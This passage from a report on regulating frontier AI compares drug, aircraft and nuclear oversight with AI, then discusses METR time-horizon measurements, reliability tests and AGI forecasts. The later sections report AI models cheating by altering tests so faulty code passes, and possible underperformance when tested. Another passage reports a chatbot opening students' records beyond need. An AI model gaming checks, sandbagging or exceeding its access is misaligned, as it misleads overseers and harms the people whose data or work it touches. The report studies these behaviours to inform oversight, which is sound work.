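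Thalidomide is also a poor argument for the new part of the 1962 law. The disaster concerned safety, which the FDA already had to review, and the law added a requirement to prove efficacy. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated that patients lost far more by missing effective new drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critical account of the agency, gives an average of 40 new drugs a year before 1962 and 16 afterwards. Peltzman also found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen. If it had not, the law held back good and bad drugs in roughly equal proportion. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he put the cost of the resulting sickness and death at $300–400 million a year.

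A comparison of the years before and after 1962 cannot separate the law's effects from those of other changes, including any increase in the difficulty of finding new drugs. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, call tighter regulation a major factor in higher development costs and risks, which leaves room for other causes. Peltzman estimated the cost of the efficacy rule alone, so his figures are not evidence against the safety review that delayed thalidomide. Carpenter and Ezell point out that European governments long had looser standards than the United States and then moved towards the American ones. Those governments probably would not have done so if they had thought strict review was a costly mistake.

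Much of the FDA's influence comes from its power to keep a drug off the market until the manufacturer has tested it, and that influence weakens once the drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, manufacturers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

### Aircraft

The worldwide risk of dying on a flight fell roughly fortyfold, from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to MIT researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) credits aviation's safety record to many overlapping measures, including approval of new designs, flight tests, compulsory accident reports and government research. Airlines also had their own incentive to make flying safe, since few people would fly if they thought it dangerous.

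Better engineering and better rules are often impossible to separate. Engineers at an equipment maker invented the alarm that warns pilots they are about to fly into a hillside, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made it compulsory on airliners in the 1970s. Without the rule, some airlines would probably have put off buying it.

Oversight made a clearer difference to how the industry learns from accidents. A manufacturer that expects lawsuits has reason to keep quiet about the cause of a crash, while government investigators publish it for every airline and manufacturer to read. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that only scheduled commercial flights in developed countries have the exceptional safety record, and that other kinds of aviation do much worse. This difference suggests that rules and professional practice matter, although private pilots also have less training and simpler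 aircraft.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. It was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and its larger engines changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high.

MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Suppose each sensor fails independently once in 100,000 hours. Both would then fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, but software that uses only one sensor would get a false reading once in 100,000 hours. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

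The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff in 2020, reconstructs what happened. In October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out how to cut the power to the controls that MCAS was moving, and the aircraft landed safely. The captain noted several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the power had been cut. The next day, the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with a new crew after MCAS had pushed its nose down more than 20 times. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing another 157 people.

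Boeing employees did much of the certification on the FAA's behalf. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the company certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who represented the FAA, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and found the delay "catastrophic". The assumed response time in federal guidance is four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

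The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had nevertheless followed the established process. Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chairman, called the aircraft "compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and its guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an existing model. Its office for overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

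The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became safer, so delegation cannot be the whole explanation. By the time of the 737 MAX, it had delegated more than it could check, to people who were not independent enough. A 2020 law limited self-certification and strengthened whistleblower protection. The Senate Commerce Committee also found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests during the aircraft's recertification.

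Having several regulators helped. China, the EU and Canada had already grounded the 737 MAX when the FAA did so three days after the second crash. Public trust in Boeing and the FAA declined, a reasonable response to what investigators had found.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear inspectors once worked from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). After a trial that began in 1974, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided in 1977 to station inspectors at the plants permanently. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* reports that the NRC assigned 20 in 1978. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC had to divert staff to the accident, so only 40 of a planned 49 resident inspectors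 were in place by the end of September. But the accident also made the programme more urgent, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector.

A resident inspector sees how a plant runs on an ordinary day, which an inspector on an announced visit may not. It is hard to tell whether resident inspectors prevented accidents, because they arrived just as the industry was retraining operators and setting up its own peer review. Lawsuits alone would probably have been too weak a deterrent. As Hatz describes, nuclear liability laws often limit what an operator has to pay and have insurers or the government cover the rest.

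Inspection did not secure lasting public support for nuclear power. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans in favour of nuclear energy fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016 and returned to 61% in 2025, although the NRC kept inspectors at the plants throughout. The polls measured support for nuclear energy rather than trust in its regulator. Energy prices and the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan probably affected that support more than anything inspectors did.

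International safeguards have a mixed record too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can weigh and count this material, yet Iraq ran a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Few countries have acquired nuclear weapons, but alliances and deterrence may explain more of that than inspections do. Safeguards also depended on politics. Hatz recounts that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control in the 1940s because it seemed designed to preserve US dominance. One of the works she reviews argues that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

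Many proposals for international agreements on AI borrow from the IAEA, but most of the analyses that Hatz reviews stress that its model would fit AI badly. Software is harder to find and count than uranium, and private companies lead AI development. Some researchers propose tracking advanced computer chips instead. But once a developer has released a trained model, anyone can copy it, which is impossible with uranium.

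### How far AI resembles these industries

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that let the FDA's system work, and find that frontier AI meets few of them so far.

| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that other companies can modify or build into larger systems |
| Harms that tests can measure | Known ones, such as liver damage, in large trials | Harms that nobody may have imagined, with unknown probabilities |
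| Tests the regulator can see | Registered trials, reported in detail | Company tests with patchy documentation |
| Few ways round the rules | Doctors and insurers make secret sales difficult | Training abroad or in secret, though large data centres are hard to hide |

These conditions could change. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, alongside statistics and clinical trials, and Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn from lighter rules for AI in the meantime. They also recognize that this gradual approach is dangerous because a catastrophe might happen before regulators have learned those lessons.

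The 737 MAX is a closer parallel to AI than the table suggests, since it was a new version of an approved product with powerful software added. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) draws on the crashes to argue that auditors should examine how companies combine AI components. It notes that the EU's AI Act does not make clear how much a company can modify a system before new legal duties apply.

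AI also lacks an agreed measure of safety. Aviation's target for the most serious failures is one in a billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and that many uses have no accident record to base them on. Testing alone could not confirm a rate as low as aviation's. After n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that a system's failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that an AI system misses fewer than one melanoma in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 melanomas without a miss, and showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion.

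Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by multiplying the known failure rates of independent parts, as in the two-sensor example. AI developers mostly cannot do the same, because a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, and two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Each new version also needs its own tests.

In all these industries, expertise is concentrated in the regulated companies, but medicine and aviation also have doctors, pilots and university scientists who can contradict a manufacturer. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that overseers without expertise of their own become "rubber stamps". It favours private auditors under public supervision because governments struggle to match private salaries. It reported that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators still depended on companies' goodwill and rarely if ever saw training data or a model's inner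 workings. The evaluators who now work inside some AI companies are the nearest equivalent to resident inspectors.

Regulating a product before it goes on sale is one practice from the older industries that carries over more easily to AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that an American manufacturer needs a special certificate to test-fly a new aircraft, and that even a test reactor needs permits. An unfinished drug on a shelf poses little danger to the public, but an AI company can use an unreleased model, or thieves can steal it. The risks of a test flight are also more local than those of an AI model that can act over the internet.

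### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that such oversight could help build public trust, though the nuclear case gives some reason to doubt this.

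The US government briefly considered an FDA-style system for AI, then rejected it. In May 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett described plans for FDA-style evaluation of AI models before release, according to the website Corsummit. By July, another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had ruled out formal licensing, as PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports. David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, told a G20 meeting that an "FDA for AI" would be a disaster. He said new medicines and aircraft can take years to win approval, while AI companies release models every two months, according to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026).

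Peltzman's findings support Sacks's argument that delay does harm. But AI companies choose how often they release models, and drug companies could also launch products faster if nobody required trials. Sacks would rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and defective products. Those laws mostly take effect after someone has been harmed, much as American drug law did after 1906.

Some people reject the slogan "FDA for AI" but keep parts of the idea. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the technology industry, calls the question of whether to have one crude and looks for narrower lessons. One is that AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected whether products work, which the FDA has required drug companies to prove since 1962. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is wary of new regulation but thinks requiring companies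 to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors is more practical than banning self-improving AI. Lorica questions who would set the criteria.

Finance offers a rival model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July 2026 that the industry and the administration could converge on something like FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could hire experts more easily than a government agency can, but the 737 MAX case is a reason to watch its independence from AI companies closely.

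August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, proposes requirements that stop short of approval. She wants companies to register frontier models before deployment and report incidents by a legal deadline, and she wants independent audits to cover testing as well as released products. August, a professional AI auditor, describes a university chatbot that had begun opening students' personal records without needing them. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it, much as the Lion Air captain did not mention the switches in his log.

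## Tests of how fast AI is improving and how reliable it is

Testers can measure the capability of AI models much better than they can measure their reliability. The case for oversight needs evidence of both, because rules and inspection methods go out of date sooner when capability rises quickly, and people will hand over work that the models still get wrong if reliability lags behind.

### How METR measures a time horizon

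METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. They pay skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task several times.

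Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results. METR (2026) sets out the formula in an analysis of its own modelling choices. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance that a model completes a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the fraction is one half whatever β is, so h is the time horizon.

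A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from professionals who had never seen the project before. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would need longer than an employee who knows the code.

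### How fast the horizon is growing

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026) gives the figure as about a working week in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

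The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about one hour. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours in the 20 months to November 2026 takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months throughout, it would have reached about 47 hours.

The two rates can differ without either being wrong. METR fits its trend to many models, while the calculation above uses only two, and either model could lie above or below the trend. METR also plots models by release date, so if the 27-hour model came out two months before the results, the same growth took 18 months and the doubling time falls to 3.8 months. The estimate also depends on the period and the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for all models since 2019 but 131 days for those since 2023. The previous, smaller set of tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023.

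Each horizon is also uncertain. For the older tasks, METR's confidence intervals often ran from half the estimate to double it. If the 27-hour figure were equally uncertain, the sum could come out as follows.

| True horizon in November 2026 | Doublings since one hour | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 hours | 3.75 | 5.3 |
| 27 hours | 4.75 | 4.2 |
| 54 hours | 5.75 | 3.5 |

Even the slowest of these rates is fast compared with lawmaking. If it continued for the two years a rule might take to go from proposal to enforcement, models' time horizons would become more than 20 times as long. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, they would become about 100 times as long.

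### How well the trend holds up

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error in those task times as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by half, every horizon would be too long by the same proportion, but the doubling time would not change.

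An error that grew with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, so METR would be underestimating the growth. Random errors probably have the opposite effect. Extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so METR infers from the noise in its timings that it has probably overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks. Its rough correction would cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%.

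The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and estimated how hard each task was for AI instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means part of the earlier growth was easier to achieve than it looks on METR's chart. It gives no reason to discount growth beyond half an hour, where difficulty rose roughly in line with the chart's scale.

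Nearly all of this evidence concerns tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train a model on such problems by automatically rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

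### Freelance projects, research tasks and judgement

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to ordinary work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the human professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

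That is a very large improvement in 13 months, on work that nobody designed to suit a machine. A client who gave every project to Fable 5.2 would still get worse work than a professional's on almost six projects out of ten. The result cannot be converted into a doubling time, because a score of 41% can double only once more.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given in its own research that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

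OpenAI's agents succeed about 50% of the time on tasks of a few hours, while METR's figure for the best public models is 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from this kind of gap that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work. At 80% success, he puts the horizon inside OpenAI at only about 12 minutes and finds that METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 times as long.

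The gap is real, but Naam's multiple probably exaggerates it. He inferred the METR-style horizons from a different index of capability, and some of the tasks OpenAI's researchers handed over may have been impossible. The hours also aren't equivalent, because if OpenAI counted the time its own researchers would need, a two-hour task there could take one of METR's newcomers a day or more. But the same difference puts AI agents at a disadvantage in practice, since employers mostly want work done within existing projects. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

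METR's new tests include some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on such tasks too, since METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish, which is one reason experts disagree about what its chart implies for human-level AI.

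### Capable models that are still unreliable

A model that succeeds half the time is useful to a programmer, who can discard the failures, but not to a patient whose melanoma it misses. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, which are much shorter. In March 2026, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success and a little over one hour for 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.6, which in the formula gives a horizon of about 20 seconds for 99% success. This last estimate is unreliable because the curve fits very short tasks badly, and METR says it would need many more tasks to measure reliability at that level. Many safety decisions have to be made at that level of reliability, but the best-known measure of AI progress provides almost no information about it.

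Small error rates also add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete a 20-step job only 54% of the time. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, and the share they catch matters as much as their error rate.

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested this kind of consistency in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), using 544 questions that are easy for people. They built these from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text. The exam did not cover medicine, but a clinic that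 used a general-purpose model to read photographs of moles would depend on an ability that still fails on easy pictures.

Another kind of unreliability is answering when one does not know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, asks factual questions and looks at the ones a model cannot answer correctly. In autumn 2026 it reported how often each model guessed on those questions instead of admitting that it did not know:

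- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 59%;
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50%;
- Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 11%;
- Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 4%.

GPT-6.2 Astra was second in the firm's overall capability ranking in November, so a high rank doesn't mean a model avoids guessing. But a low guessing rate isn't enough to make a model accurate. A model that knows the answers to 90 questions in 100 and guesses wrongly on 59% of the others gives about six false answers. A model that knows only 40 and guesses wrongly on 11% of the others gives nearly seven, and they make up a larger share of the answers it gives. Users need to know both how much a model knows and how often it guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

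Models also differ in how often they cheat, for example by altering a test so that a faulty program passes. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results from 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models may cheat more or less often in everyday work than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

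The three strongest models in this group cheated far less than the other two, so capability and good conduct can improve together. But the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests guessed most in Artificial Analysis's tests. Two Google models differed widely, at 8.0% and 62.8%. So a developer's reputation or a single good result isn't much help in judging a particular model, and someone has to test each version for each fault.

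### Why the tests are wearing out

A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how this happened to METR, where she works. In March 2026, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks to tell where the model would start to fail. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It addressed this problem with the harder tasks behind the 27-hour figure.

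When a model nears the top of a test, a few tasks can decide its result. METR found that leaving out the tasks it had made public cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks at which the model was unusually good. The drop could also have meant that the model had seen the answers during training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine even though its results were strictly better. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve fell more steeply and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

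The original figure from March 2025 had similar problems. *How to game the METR plot* observes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at around 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and at none lasting two to four. The seemingly precise estimate of 59 minutes for the model came from a single curve that had to fit both results.

Writing longer tasks solves the problem only for a while, and each round takes more work. Having two professionals each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. If the models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will have doubled again before a small team finishes. METR already relies on expert judgement for many tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts supplied 29% of the task lengths in the older set because METR could not get enough valid human times.

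Testers must also check whether a result means what it appears to mean. A model can raise its score by cheating, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and score them again. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and then behave better than it would in use or hide what it can do. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR reported finding many cases of cheating when it evaluated GPT-5, but concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR based this conclusion partly on OpenAI's own answers to a list of questions. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, reported that such checking is becoming harder with newer models.

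Outside evaluators can also test only what their access allows. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it and used five tasks. It looked at whether the model could greatly speed up AI research and did not try to judge whether the model had safe goals. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, for which it had much deeper access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, the company said, it could help other developers advance. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's conclusions without being able to check them.

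### What a regulator can learn from tests

If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, a regulator knows that it can do so. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or it may have deliberately underperformed. Capability tests therefore establish a minimum for what a model can do, and a regulator who treats that minimum as a maximum will sometimes clear a model that is more capable than the test showed.

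Tests are also good for comparing models. A regulator that runs the same scenarios on each new version can see that one model cheats in 1% of runs and another in 60%, even if neither figure holds exactly outside the laboratory. The trend in time horizons holds under most changes to the analysis, so it is a reasonable basis for deciding how often to repeat the tests. If time horizons double around every four months, they would double about three times between annual inspections.

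Tests cannot show that serious failures are rare enough. METR makes about 1,000 runs when it measures one model's time horizon. If a safety test of the same size found no failures, the 3/n rule would only put the true failure rate below about 0.3%, and only for situations like the ones tested. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.3% and ten million conversations a day would fail 30,000 times a day, so a regulator would also need reports of what goes wrong after release.

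A longer time horizon does not measure how dangerous a model is. A model can get better at software without any change in how well it assesses skin moles, and whether a rise in capability makes harm more likely depends on who can use the model, for what, and with which safeguards. METR says its published horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models, because it skips some releases and publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public. A regulator relying on those figures would learn nothing about an unreleased model that a developer was using in-house.

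## Forecasts and disputes about human-level AI

Time horizons show how fast AI is improving at certain tasks, but nobody knows what time horizon would amount to human-level AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who extrapolate the trend, say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would make AI more valuable to its developer than all the developer's human programmers. People also mean different things by "human-level", so two people can predict dates decades apart even when they expect much the same AI systems.

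### Three ways to define human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI in economic terms. The system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

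Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition seems to include robotics, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes, so a machine that drafts perfect contracts but can't plaster a wall would not qualify.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI with a person instead of a workforce, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tests cover ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10% of the total score, and are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from decades of mental testing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics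 and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what they learn.

Two imaginary systems show how far the definitions can diverge.

| System | Economic definition | Task-based definition | Cognitive profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap software that beats nearly all professionals at desk work but has no body and retains nothing it learns, so it relies on written notes | Passes | Fails, because it can't do physical work | Fails, because it scores zero for memory storage |
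| A system that equals a well-educated adult in all ten abilities but costs 50 times as much as a human worker | Fails on cost | Fails on cost | Passes |

The software in the top row would change the economy far more than the system below it, but Hendrycks and colleagues count only the second as AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the cognitive profile with specifying exactly whom an AI has to match. But it leaves open whether an AI passes if it performs well only when prompted. That gap matters for oversight, since a model that acts only when prompted is easier to control than one that pursues its own plans. More precise wording may not settle the argument. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers dispute the concepts of intelligence and generality themselves.

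### Surveys of AI researchers

The oldest forecasts in regular use come from asking experts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040–2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) give these results:

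| Year of survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

Researchers' forecast date for human-level AI barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier within a single year. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that it surprised these researchers as much as everyone else. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

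The wording of a survey question can change the forecast more than any news has. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. The median answer was 2116, almost 70 years later than the median for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job too. Researchers who give both answers can't have a settled view of the date, and quoting only one of the dates hides this.

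Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. Epoch AI describes a survey from around the start of 2025 of 421 people whom the website AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years earlier than the median in the 2023 survey. AI progress between the surveys may explain part of that gap, but most of the 421 were also worried about AI, and people who expect dramatic change are more likely to read a newsletter about it. Conference authors are a selected group too, since people who doubt a field's potential tend not to join it.

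### What a standing panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to record the same people's predictions over three years. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute also surveys superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, and members of the public.

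In April and May 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that AGI, by the economic definition, would exist before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI is 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

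Panel members were also predicting one another's judgments, since the question was whether more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. A system could meet the definition for years before a majority acknowledged it. According to a note on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier report that confused a forecast of what the panel would conclude with a forecast of what would happen.

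The public expects slower AI progress than experts do. Asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% success, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Experts also expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Yet in opinion polls nearly two-thirds of Americans say AI is developing too fast. These views are compatible, but they mean that much of the demand for oversight comes from people who may be underestimating how much AI activity there will be to oversee.

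All three groups probably forecast too late a date for AI to complete the eight-hour tasks. During the survey, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success, about what the groups had predicted for the end of the year. If that figure has since doubled every 3.6 months, like the better-known horizon at 50% success, it passed eight hours around October 2026. A slower rate would delay this by months rather than the decade that the public's median forecast implies.

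### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *AI 2027* defines its milestones by what a company would choose to do, which avoids disputes over the word "AGI". A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a developer would rather keep the AI and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

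Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had been the most bullish of them, giving a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

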